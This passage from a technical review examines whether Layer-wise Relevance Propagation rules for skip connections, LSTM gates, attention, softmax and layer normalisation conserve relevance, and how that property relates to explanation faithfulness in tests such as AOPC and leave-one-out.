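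| Unchanged skip connections receive relevance | Split | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | Equal | 0.510 |
| No | By absolute value | 0.510 |
| Yes | Equal | 0.517 |
| Yes | By absolute value | 0.545 |

Grad-CAM, which weights the last feature maps by their gradients, scored 0.371, and conventional LRP scored 0.011. The splitting rule accounts for only part of the lead over these two methods. The method that uses this rule also rounds the finished heatmap to eight levels, and without rounding, the score of one version fell by 0.134, from 0.510 to 0.376. The choices in the table changed the score by at most 0.035. Since rounding cannot reverse the order of two pixels, and the test uses only their order, the gain from rounding must come from how the software orders tied pixels.

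Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, apply the same absolute-value split to every addition in a network. Their program, DynamicLRP, has a rule for each of 47 basic operations instead of one for each type of layer. In 15 networks it covered 99.92 percent of the operations. PyTorch does not store the inputs to an addition, because the derivative of a sum is 1 whatever its inputs are. DynamicLRP therefore postpones the split until it has recovered their values from operations further down.

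Their test also removes parts of the image, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measures the area between the two curves. DynamicLRP scored 1.77 on VGG16, against 1.69 for Zennit, but this is little evidence about the split because VGG16 has no skip connections. A vision transformer has many, and on one DynamicLRP scored 1.46, the same as AttnLRP, a set of rules made for transformers. Lee and Millan Arias had tuned their rules to behave like AttnLRP's for that comparison, so the tie shows that their program works but doesn't show that absolute values are the better choice.

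Chefer and colleagues keep the signed ratio and rescale its results. Let S_u and S_v be the total relevance that the ratio rule gives to the two branches, and S the total that arrived. They multiply every score in the first branch by

|S_u| / (|S_u| + |S_v|) · S / S_u

and treat the second branch likewise. If each branch holds a single value, shares of 300 and −299 become 0.501 and 0.499, as with the absolute-value split. The formula divides by S_u, which can be zero, but |S_u| / S_u is only a sign, so a program can avoid that division.

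They prove that each branch's total then lies between 0 and S, but the proof doesn't cover the individual scores. Suppose a second value has the contributions reversed, with −2.99 from the first branch and 3.00 from the second, and both values have a relevance of 1. Each branch then holds scores of 300 and −299, so S_u and S_v are both 1 and S is 2. The normalisation factor is therefore exactly 1, which leaves the exploded scores unchanged. Applying an absolute-value split to each value separately would have prevented this.

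### Gates

Gates create a different kind of small denominator. An LSTM multiplies a signal z_s by a gate z_g between 0 and 1:

z_j = z_g · z_s

There is no obvious way to divide the relevance of a product between its factors. The signal times its derivative equals z_s · z_g, and so does the gate times its derivative, so either factor could receive all of the relevance. Arras and colleagues compared four rules. The table shows how each rule divides a relevance of 1 between a gate of 0.50 and a signal of −0.49. The last column gives scores from the word-removal test described earlier, where random removal scores 0.

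| Rule | Gate's fraction | Shares (gate, signal) | ε on film reviews | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-prop | z_g / (z_g + z_s) | 50, −49 | 0.2 | 15 |
| LRP-abs | \|z_g\| / (\|z_g\| + \|z_s\|) | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.001 | −1 |
| LRP-half | 1/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.001 | −3 |
| LRP-all | 0 | 0, 1 | 0.001 | 97 |

LRP-prop needed the larger constant because it divides by z_g + z_s, a sum that the network never computes. The signal usually comes from a hyperbolic tangent and lies between −1 and 1, so every gate value has a signal that cancels it. The product of gate and signal is not small at that point. In the example it is −0.245, and so is the relevance when the coefficient is 1. The shares are then −12.25 and 12.0, although neither factor exceeds 0.5 in size. LRP-prop lacks the protection that LRP-0 has in a ReLU network because the relevance does not shrink along with the divisor.

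The other three rules avoid this in different ways. The denominator in LRP-abs is at least as large as the sigmoid gate, which is always positive. LRP-half has no denominator. LRP-all treats the gate as a fixed weight, so the product has a single contribution, z_g · z_s, which is also its pre-activation, and the ratio of the two is always 1. LRP-half and LRP-all therefore use the constant of 0.001 only in the network's ordinary linear layers, while LRP-abs also adds it to its own denominator.

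LRP-abs and LRP-half are stable and conserve relevance at the product, yet they did no better than random removal. Arras and colleagues found the same pattern in a simpler test, training 50 LSTMs with a single memory cell to add two numbers hidden in a longer sequence. LRP-all placed 99.95 percent of the absolute relevance on the two numbers, LRP-half 54 percent, and the other two rules 18 percent. None of the rules used a stabiliser in this test. The results probably differ because relevance given to a gate passes to everything that influenced the gate, including inputs that are not part of the sum.

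The film-review model offers some evidence that LRP-all can assign relevance to words that act mainly by opening or closing gates, such as negations. In 213 two-word phrases like "not good" that the model classified as negative, the negation received an average relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. Some relevance evidently reaches negations through the signal path.

### Attention

Attention has the same problem as a gate, but with sums of products. In a transformer, each word or image patch is a token, and attention lets a token collect information from the others. Token j computes a weight A_ji for every token i, and its output is a weighted average of the other tokens' values:

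O_jp = Σ_i A_ji · V_ip

Here V_ip is the p-th value of token i. The weights are positive and sum to 1. Both the weights and the values depend on the input.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive rules for such operations by replacing each one with its first-order approximation and sharing out relevance in proportion to the terms. For O_jp, a weight times its derivative is A_ji · V_ip, and a value times its derivative is also A_ji · V_ip. Adding up the terms for all the weights and all the values therefore counts every product twice:

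Σ_i A_ji · V_ip + Σ_i V_ip · A_ji = 2 · O_jp

For the shares to sum to R_jp, the denominator has to be 2 · O_jp. With a stabiliser, the relevance of an attention weight is

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji · V_ip · R_jp / (2 · O_jp + ε)

The relevance of a value V_ip is the sum of the same terms over j instead of p. As written, the rule doesn't give ε the same sign as O_jp, so its denominator is still zero when O_jp = −ε/2.

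The output is near zero when the weighted positive and negative values nearly cancel. Two tokens with weights of 0.5 and values of 6.00 and −5.98 contribute 3.00 and −2.99, as in the running example. With a relevance of 1 and no stabiliser, the weights receive 150 and −149.5, and so do the values. Each share is half as large as in that example, but there are twice as many, so the absolute values again add up to 599.

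*XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the attention weights as constants, which makes attention a linear layer and sends all the relevance to the values. This is the counterpart of LRP-all for attention. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* calls this approach CP-LRP and notes that it passes no relevance through the softmax that produced the weights. LRP-all removes the division only because a gated signal is a single term, whereas attention sums many terms, so the ratio remains. In the example, the values receive relevances of 300 and −299.

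Whether this does any damage again depends on the incoming relevance R_jp. If it has the form O_jp · c, the small output cancels. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses this to show that one can implement AttnLRP's transformer rules as a version of Gradient×Input by changing only the non-linear operations. For the product of weights and values, this means halving both derivatives. The backward pass then carries c instead of R_jp and never divides by O_jp.

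Removing the division does not by itself give good explanations of transformers. In Lee and Millan Arias's test on the vision transformer, unmodified Gradient×Input scored −0.003, while a random ranking scored −0.023 and AttnLRP scored 1.46. Since Gradient×Input has no small denominators, its near-random score must have other causes.

#### The softmax rule

The attention weights come from a softmax, which turns scores x_i into positive numbers that sum to 1:

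s_i = e^(x_i) / Σ_k e^(x_k)

Achtibat and colleagues report that earlier attempts to apply standard LRP rules to this step could be numerically unstable. Their own rule contains no ratio, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* derives it in a few lines. Assume that each output's relevance is R_j = s_j · d_j, where d_j is the derivative of the network's output with respect to s_j. The derivative of s_j with respect to x_i is s_i · (1 − s_i) if i = j and −s_i · s_j otherwise. The chain rule then gives

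R(x_i) = x_i · (s_i · d_i − s_i · Σ_j s_j · d_j) = x_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ_j R_j)

Every d_j appears multiplied by its own s_j, so the rule never has to compute R_j / s_j. That division can be numerically unstable because a softmax output can be as small as 10⁻²⁰.

The rule does not conserve relevance among the scores. With scores of 2 and 0, the softmax outputs are 0.881 and 0.119. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the scores receive 0.238 and 0. Achtibat and colleagues note that the constant term of a first-order approximation absorbs part of the relevance, as a bias does, which technically violates conservation.

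Large shares of opposite sign can also occur here without any division, because adding the same amount to every score changes the factor x_i in the rule but leaves the softmax unchanged.

| Scores | Softmax outputs | Relevance of the scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.881, 0.119 | 0.24, 0 | 0.24 |
| 12 and 10 | 0.881, 0.119 | 1.43, −1.19 | 0.24 |
| 102 and 100 | 0.881, 0.119 | 12.2, −11.9 | 0.24 |

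CP-LRP avoids this by sending no relevance through the softmax, so it cannot explain why a token attended to one word rather than another.

### Layer normalisation

Transformers also normalise their activations. Layer normalisation takes a group of N values, subtracts their mean, and divides by their standard deviation:

y_j = α · (x_j − mean), with α = 1 / (standard deviation)

A learned scale and shift usually follow. Subtracting the mean causes cancellation whenever a value is close to the mean. For example, the values 4, 2, 4 and 5.96 have a mean of 3.99, so the first value minus the mean is 0.01. The first value contributes 3.00 to this difference (4 minus a quarter of 4), and the other three together contribute −2.99. A ratio rule divides these contributions by 0.01, so it assigns them 300 and −299 times the relevance being distributed.

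The division by the standard deviation causes a separate problem for conservation. If all the inputs double, the mean and the standard deviation double too, and the output stays the same. (This ignores a tiny constant that real implementations add.) The output therefore has a derivative of zero in the direction of x:

Σ_i x_i · ∂y_j / ∂x_i = 0

The left side is the sum of the Gradient×Input terms for the inputs. The inputs receive a total relevance of zero, however much relevance y_j has.

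*XAI for Transformers* solves this second problem by treating α as a constant during the backward pass. This leaves a linear layer that subtracts the mean, and the ratio rule for linear layers conserves relevance. The first problem remains because α cancels from the ratio, leaving x_j minus the mean as the denominator. AttnLRP instead passes each output's relevance unchanged to the input in the same position. The table compares these treatments for the first output in the example, with a relevance of 1.

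| Treatment | First value | Other three values | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives of the full operation | 300 | −300 | 0 |
| Constant α with the ratio rule | 300 | −299 | 1 |
| Identity rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The identity rule has no denominator, but it ignores the other values' effect on the mean. In the second treatment, the small divisor again cancels if the relevance is proportional to y_j. The learned shift can prevent this cancellation, as a bias can. A shift of 1 makes the final output about 1 even if y_j is nearly zero, and dividing all of the output's relevance by the centred value makes the result explode again.

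#### Relevance that vanishes in hierarchical transformers

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) found the zero total in practice in vision transformers that reduce the resolution of the image in stages, such as Swin and PVT. AttnLRP has no rules for the operations that reduce the resolution, so a program that applies it to these networks uses raw gradients there instead, and the normalisations in those layers push the relevance towards zero. In five such networks, the relevance either fell to exactly zero deep inside the network or grew severalfold.

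The failure was not visible in the heatmaps. A map whose scores sum to zero still has a highest-scoring pixel, and that pixel can fall on the object, so such maps passed the usual localisation tests. Detecting the failure requires printing the total relevance of every layer.

HiLRP adds a guard to normalisation layers to stop them from zeroing the relevance in this way. It also uses CP-LRP for attention and a z-plus rule for merging neighbouring patches. More generally, Nishankar and colleagues sort a network's operations into four types (linear maps, products of two input-dependent factors, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements) and assign each type one conserving rule. They report that conservation held to machine precision. The guarantee does not cover networks with operations outside these types, such as MobileViT, which normalises globally.

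### Scaling factors in hyperbolic networks

Hyperbolic networks represent data in a curved space suited to tree-like hierarchies. To convert between this space and ordinary coordinates, they multiply a vector x by a factor α(x) that depends only on the vector's length. Xiong and colleagues' rule, LRP-radial-all, handles this factor the way LRP-all handles a gate. It leaves each coordinate's relevance unchanged and gives none to the factor, so it involves no division.

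They compare it with a version of LRP-half that gives half the relevance to the signal and half to the factor, then spreads the factor's half over the coordinates in proportion to x_i². This version conserves relevance, and its denominator, the sum of the squares, is zero only if the whole vector is zero. Both rules are sound by the standards applied so far.

They differ when a program computes the same function in more steps. The Poincaré and Lorentz models are equivalent descriptions of hyperbolic space, but one conversion takes one multiplication in the first and two in the second. Suppose the vector is (0.3, 0.4), with a relevance of 1 on the first coordinate and 0 on the second.

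| Rule | One multiplication | Two multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-half | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| LRP-radial-all | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

LRP-half gives different explanations for two networks with identical outputs, even though every total is correct. It also continues to mix the coordinates as the curvature goes to zero, when the conversion does nothing. Xiong and colleagues prove that among rules that give the signal a fixed fraction of the relevance and spread the rest by squares, only the one that gives the signal all of the relevance avoids both problems. They describe its accuracy in experiments on images and brain recordings as competitive, with about the same running time as Gradient×Input.

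### Exact conservation and its conditions

Most of the rules for these operations conserve relevance exactly at the operation itself, but some do so only under conditions.

| Operation | Rule | Conserves relevance exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Equal split | Always |
| Addition | Absolute-value split | Unless both branches are zero |
| Addition | Chefer and colleagues' normalisation | If both branch totals are nonzero |
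| Gate or scaling factor | LRP-all, LRP-half, LRP-radial-all | Always, except LRP-half for a zero vector |
| Attention product | AttnLRP | If no output is zero and ε = 0 |
| Attention product | CP-LRP | If no output is zero and ε = 0 |
| Softmax | AttnLRP | No |
| Layer normalisation | Constant α with the ratio rule | If no value equals the mean, ε = 0 and the shift receives nothing |
| Layer normalisation | Identity rule | Always |

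A correct total at the input also requires conservation in every linear layer, where biases and stabilisers can absorb relevance. Skip connections can cause a further loss in Otsuki and colleagues' method. The absolute-value split can give relevance to a neuron with only negative contributions, which a plain ReLU network would have switched off, and the z-plus rule loses that relevance. This loss appears to be rare. Otsuki and colleagues tested ResNet50 on 100 ImageNet pictures and found that the total relevance matched the predicted probability at the input, the first block and the last block.

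## Does exact conservation make an explanation better?

An exact total is not enough to make an explanation good. Shares of 300 and −299 conserve a relevance of 1 but make the inputs look hundreds of times more important than the neuron they feed. Equal shares also conserve it but carry no information about the inputs. An exact total may not be necessary either. The epsilon rule gives up part of the relevance to keep the shares small, and a map filtered with a large ε may lose most of the output score and still rank the inputs correctly.

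### One equation for many shares

For a neuron with n inputs, conservation is one equation in n unknown shares, so it determines the shares only when n = 1. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f = x_1 · x_2 at x_1 = x_2 = 1. Integrated Gradients gives each input 1/2 if its path starts at (0, 0), but gives x_1 0 and x_2 1 if it starts at (1, 0). Both pairs sum to the change in the output, which is 1 in each case.

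Sarpong and Commey also note that some LRP rules can give relevance to an input that has no effect on the function. This happens in a small network without biases whose inputs are x_1 = 3 and x_2 = 1. Hidden ReLU neurons A and B both copy x_1, C copies x_2, and the output is A − B + C. A and B cancel, so the output is 1 whatever the value of x_1.

| Rule | R_1 | R_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
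| Z-plus rule | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0.1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The z-plus rule conserves relevance exactly, but it ignores B's negative contribution and so gives three quarters of the score to an input that makes no difference to the output. The epsilon rule loses 17 percent of the score but gives the rest to the right input.

### What a correct total is good for

If the scores sum to the output, they have the same units as the output. This matters most in regression, where the output may be a temperature. Higgs and colleagues point out that regression has no class boundary to use as a reference point for an explanation, so users want to interpret the size and direction of each effect. Suppose a forecast is 3 degrees above normal, with one region contributing 2 degrees and another contributing 1. If stabilisers absorb 40 percent of the relevance, the map gives 1.2 and 0.6,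 leaving 1.2 of the 3 degrees unexplained.

How meaningful the units are depends on what an output of zero means. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, observe that LRP explains how far an output is from zero, which suits a classifier whose zero means "undecided". Many classifiers learn only to give the correct class the highest output, and for them the undecided point is probably some positive value. Also, unless the function is linear, removing an input with a relevance score of 2 doesn't necessarily lower the output by 2.

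Conservation also makes scores comparable across images. Suppose a group of pixels should have a relevance of 2 in each of two images, but the neurons that pass relevance to it are strongly active in the first and weakly active in the second. If the stabilisers let through 90 percent of the relevance in the first image and 45 percent in the second, the maps show 1.8 and 0.9. A reader would wrongly conclude that the group mattered half as much in the second image.

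The third argument is practical. A programmer knows in advance what the total should be, though not what the right explanation is, so the total is one of the few things they can check. A wrong total can reveal a missing path, a bias or a leak, and Nishankar and colleagues discovered the vanishing relevance in hierarchical transformers this way.

### Rescaling the finished map

Software can multiply a finished map by a constant so that it sums to the output score. This restores the total but not the proportions, because neurons lose different fractions of their relevance. Suppose two hidden neurons have a relevance of 1 each, pre-activations of 10 and 0.1, and one input each. With ε = 0.1, the first passes on 0.99 and the second 0.50. Multiplying both scores by 1.34 restores the total of 2, but the inputs then score 1.33 and 0.67 instead of 1 each.

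When some relevance is negative, rescaling the scores to restore the total can make them worse. In an example from the section on the epsilon rule, neurons with relevances of 5 and −4 passed down 2.50 and −3.96, which sum to −1.46 instead of 1. Dividing both scores by −1.46 restores the total but changes them to −1.71 and 2.71, so both signs are wrong.

Rescaling each neuron's shares separately would only bring back LRP-0, as shown earlier.

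### Removing inputs in order of relevance

Faithfulness is how well the scores predict what happens to the output when someone removes or alters the inputs. The usual test removes inputs one after another, starting with the most relevant, and records how quickly the output falls. Samek and colleagues set out a version for images that replaces small regions with random pixel values. If x^(k) is the image after k replacements and L is their total number, the result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

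AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k (f(x^(0)) − f(x^(k)))

with k running from 0 to L. The researchers average this over all the images. A steep early fall gives a large value.

In the small network above, removing an input means setting it to zero. LRP-0 and the epsilon rule rank x_2 first, so the output drops from 1 to 0 at the first removal and stays there, and the AOPC is 2/3. The z-plus rule ranks x_1 first, so the output stays at 1 until the second removal, and the AOPC is 1/3.

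Samek and colleagues applied the test to 5,040 photographs from each of three datasets: ImageNet, SUN397 and MIT Places. They replaced 100 regions of 9 × 9 pixels in each photograph, or 15.7 percent of the image, and repeated the process ten times. LRP did better than both the size of the gradient and deconvolution, an older method that passes signals back through the filters without normalising them.

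Samek and colleagues also compared the epsilon rule, with ε = 0.01 and ε = 100, with the alpha-beta rule, with α = 2 and β = 1, which they present as the way to achieve exact conservation. The epsilon rule did slightly better, as it had for Fisher vectors. They took the settings from the original LRP paper and expected the two rules to perform similarly if tuned. Exact conservation brought no advantage here, but they did not measure how much relevance the epsilon rule lost. An experiment that relates this loss to faithfulness would have to vary ε on one network and record both the AOPC and the total relevance that reaches the input.

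Using different rules at different depths has little to do with conservation either. Sarpong and Commey report that the scheme in Montavon and colleagues' 2019 overview of LRP, which varies the rule from layer to layer, empirically produces more faithful maps than any single rule. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also recommend a mixture of rules. But in a network without biases, LRP-0 alone already conserves relevance exactly. A mixture can't conserve relevance any better, so its advantage has to come from how it divides the relevance.

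### What a ranking leaves out

The AOPC depends only on the order in which the relevance scores rank the regions, so multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change it. If uniform losses reduced a map's total relevance to 22 percent of the output score, as in the earlier 16-layer example, the map would get the same AOPC as if it had kept the full total. Samek and colleagues count this independence from conservation in the test's favour, because it gives LRP no built-in advantage. It also means that the test provides no evidence about whether the total matters.

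A ranking also hides explosions, because scores of 300, 1 and −299 are ranked the same way as scores of 3, 2 and 1. Grouping pixels into regions can hide them too, if each region's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. The inputs of a convolutional neuron lie close together, so its shares of 300 and −299 will often fall within one region and add only 1 to that region's score. Finally, the test replaces only the first 100 of about 640 regions, so it reveals little about negative scores, which come last.

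If the stabiliser takes more relevance from some neurons than from others, the ranking can change, which can also change the AOPC. The test then measures the effect on the ranking, but it cannot separate the effect of the lost relevance from the effects of the rule's other properties.

A test of the scores' sizes would compare the score of the removed inputs with the actual fall in the output. In the small network, removing x_2 lowers the output by 1. LRP-0 gives x_2 a score of exactly 1, the epsilon rule gives it 0.83, and the z-plus rule gives it 0.25. The epsilon rule's error comes from the relevance it loses, and the z-plus rule's much larger error comes from assigning relevance to the wrong input.

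### References derived from physics

Higgs and colleagues object to removal tests for a different reason. Weather variables depend on one another, so changing one alone can create a state that never occurs in nature, and the network's response to that state may mean little.

For the Lorenz-63 system they could avoid removal, because they know the equations the network is trained to imitate. They derived a reference for each family of methods. The one for LRP and Gradient×Input multiplies each variable by the derivative of the true forecast with respect to that variable. At 500 points, they checked whether each method's scores matched its reference in sign, most influential variable, and ranking of the three variables. They also computed the correlation between the absolute values of the scores and the reference.

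They tested three versions of LRP. The first used the epsilon rule with ε = 0.1 in every layer, and the others replaced it in the penultimate layer with the gamma rule or the z-plus rule. All the methods except the z-plus version had size correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 when measured against their own family's reference. The z-plus version also had a correlation of only 0.68 with Gradient×Input, compared with 0.95 for the other two LRP versions.

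Replacing the epsilon rule with the z-plus rule made the layer conserve relevance, apart from the bias, but the explanation then matched the reference less closely. Higgs and colleagues attribute the poorer match to the asymmetric treatment of positive and negative contributions, which often balance each other in weather and climate.

This evidence has two limits. The reference is Gradient×Input applied to the true equations, so it favours rules that behave like Gradient×Input. The comparison also tests the network as well as the explanation, since a perfect explanation of a network that had learned the wrong dynamics would score badly. This matters here because agreement with the references tended to be poorest where the network's forecasts were most accurate.

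Multiplying every score by the same factor changes none of the four measures, nor the AOPC. But the size correlation pools the 500 points, so it would fall if a stabiliser absorbed much more relevance at some points than at others. It is therefore more informative about lost relevance than a ranking within each input.

### Leave-one-out scores

Leave-one-out removes each input in turn, with the others left in place, and records how much the output falls. For a linear function, the scores are the contributions w_i x_i, the same as under LRP-0. For other functions, the scores may not add up to the output.

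The running example shows this. If the neuron has a ReLU activation and feeds the output through a weight of 100, the output is 1. Removing the first input switches the neuron off, so the output falls by 1. Removing the second raises the output to 300. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 1 and −299, which sum to −298, while the LRP-0 scores are 300 and −299, which sum to the output of 1. LRP-0 gives the correct score for the second input, but its score for the first is 300 times too high because its linear arithmetic allows the neuron to go far below zero.

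*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* uses the product x_1 · x_2 · x_3 as an example, with inputs 2, 3 and 4. A program can start by multiplying either the first two numbers or the last two, and LRP splits the relevance equally between the two factors at each multiplication.

| Method | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, computed as (x_1 · x_2) · x_3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
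| LRP, computed as x_1 · (x_2 · x_3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Both LRP explanations conserve the output of 24, but they give different scores for the same function. Leave-one-out scores do not sum to 24, yet they correctly measure the effect of setting each input to zero, since doing so for any input makes the product zero.

The paper found the same kind of disagreement in trained networks. These networks used attention without a softmax, where a program can also multiply the matrices in either order, and were trained on small images of handwritten digits. Two networks with the same weights, and therefore identical outputs, received AttnLRP maps with a correlation of only 0.79. The maps' correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07.

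A second experiment compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which sends no relevance through the softmax. It used BERT, a language transformer, on single-sentence film reviews from SST and longer ones from IMDB. The removal gap in the table is the result of deleting the least relevant words first minus the result of deleting the most relevant words first, and a larger gap is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Removal gap, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal gap, IMDB |
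|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Integrated Gradients is the clearest case against using conservation to measure an explanation's quality. Its scores sum to the change in the output by construction, but they had almost no correlation with leave-one-out scores. On IMDB, the words it scored as least relevant had more effect on the model than those it scored as most relevant.

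The comparison between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is harder to interpret. CP-LRP avoids AttnLRP's softmax rule, which can lose relevance, but it also ignores everything that influenced the attention weights. Its higher correlation on SST may therefore not be due to conservation, and it did slightly worse on the removal test there. The paper applied CP-LRP's treatment to one layer at a time and found that it helped most in the middle and later layers. It attributes this to the softmax rule's linear approximation, which can misestimate the effect of removing an input completely.

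Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard too. AttnLRP and CP-LRP both had larger removal gaps than leave-one-out, about twice as large on IMDB. A likely reason is repetition. If a review praises a film twice, removing either passage alone changes little, so leave-one-out gives each a low score, even though removing both would change the prediction.

None of these figures penalises a uniform loss of relevance, because the researchers normalised every map to sum to one.

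### Relevance lost at positional embeddings

A transformer's attention does not by itself account for the order of tokens, so many models add a vector that encodes each token's position to its embedding, the vector that represents its content. LRP for transformers usually reports the relevance of the embeddings and leaves out that of the position vectors. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that this omission violates conservation, and they recover the missing relevance by applying the epsilon rule to the sum of the two vectors.

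This adds another denominator that can cancel, since a coordinate's content and position values can have opposite signs.

Bakish and colleagues measured positional relevance in three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer. They then masked 10 to 90 percent of each image in order of relevance and compared their method with AttnLRP, which it builds on. The table shows the differences for the predicted class, in points of area under the accuracy curve. Positive numbers are improvements.

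| Model | Positional share of relevance | Masking least relevant first | Masking most relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16.75% | +6.29 | −0.78 |
| Small | 22.39% | +2.82 | +1.38 |
| Base | 9.22% | +2.79 | +0.87 |

The method did better in every test that masked the least relevant parts first. In tests that masked the most relevant parts first, it did worse in half the cases, counting both those that used the predicted class and those that used the target class. The gains also didn't increase with the amount of relevance recovered. The small model had the largest positional share, but the tiny model gained the most in one test and did worse in the other.

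The improvement in these results must come from where the added relevance lies, not from the corrected total. Multiplying the tiny model's AttnLRP map by 1.2 would also restore the total, but it would not change any result because the tests use only the ranking. According to Bakish and colleagues, positional relevance spreads over whole objects, while AttnLRP concentrates on a few patches.

They also tested LLaMA-2 7B, a language model that encodes position inside its attention layers, after fine-tuning it on IMDB reviews. In a test where higher scores are better, AttnLRP scored 0.779, positional relevance alone 0.771, and the two together 0.796. Positional relevance alone did almost as well as AttnLRP, even though it leaves out all the relevance of the words' content.

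The combined map does not conserve relevance either. Bakish and colleagues collect positional relevance separately at each layer and keep only the positive scores before adding everything up, so that negative relevance from later layers cannot cancel useful positional scores. Without this step, the result on LLaMA-2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759. The step is risky when a ratio has become very large. If content receives 300 and position receives −299, they sum to 1, but keeping only the positive score leaves the token with 300.
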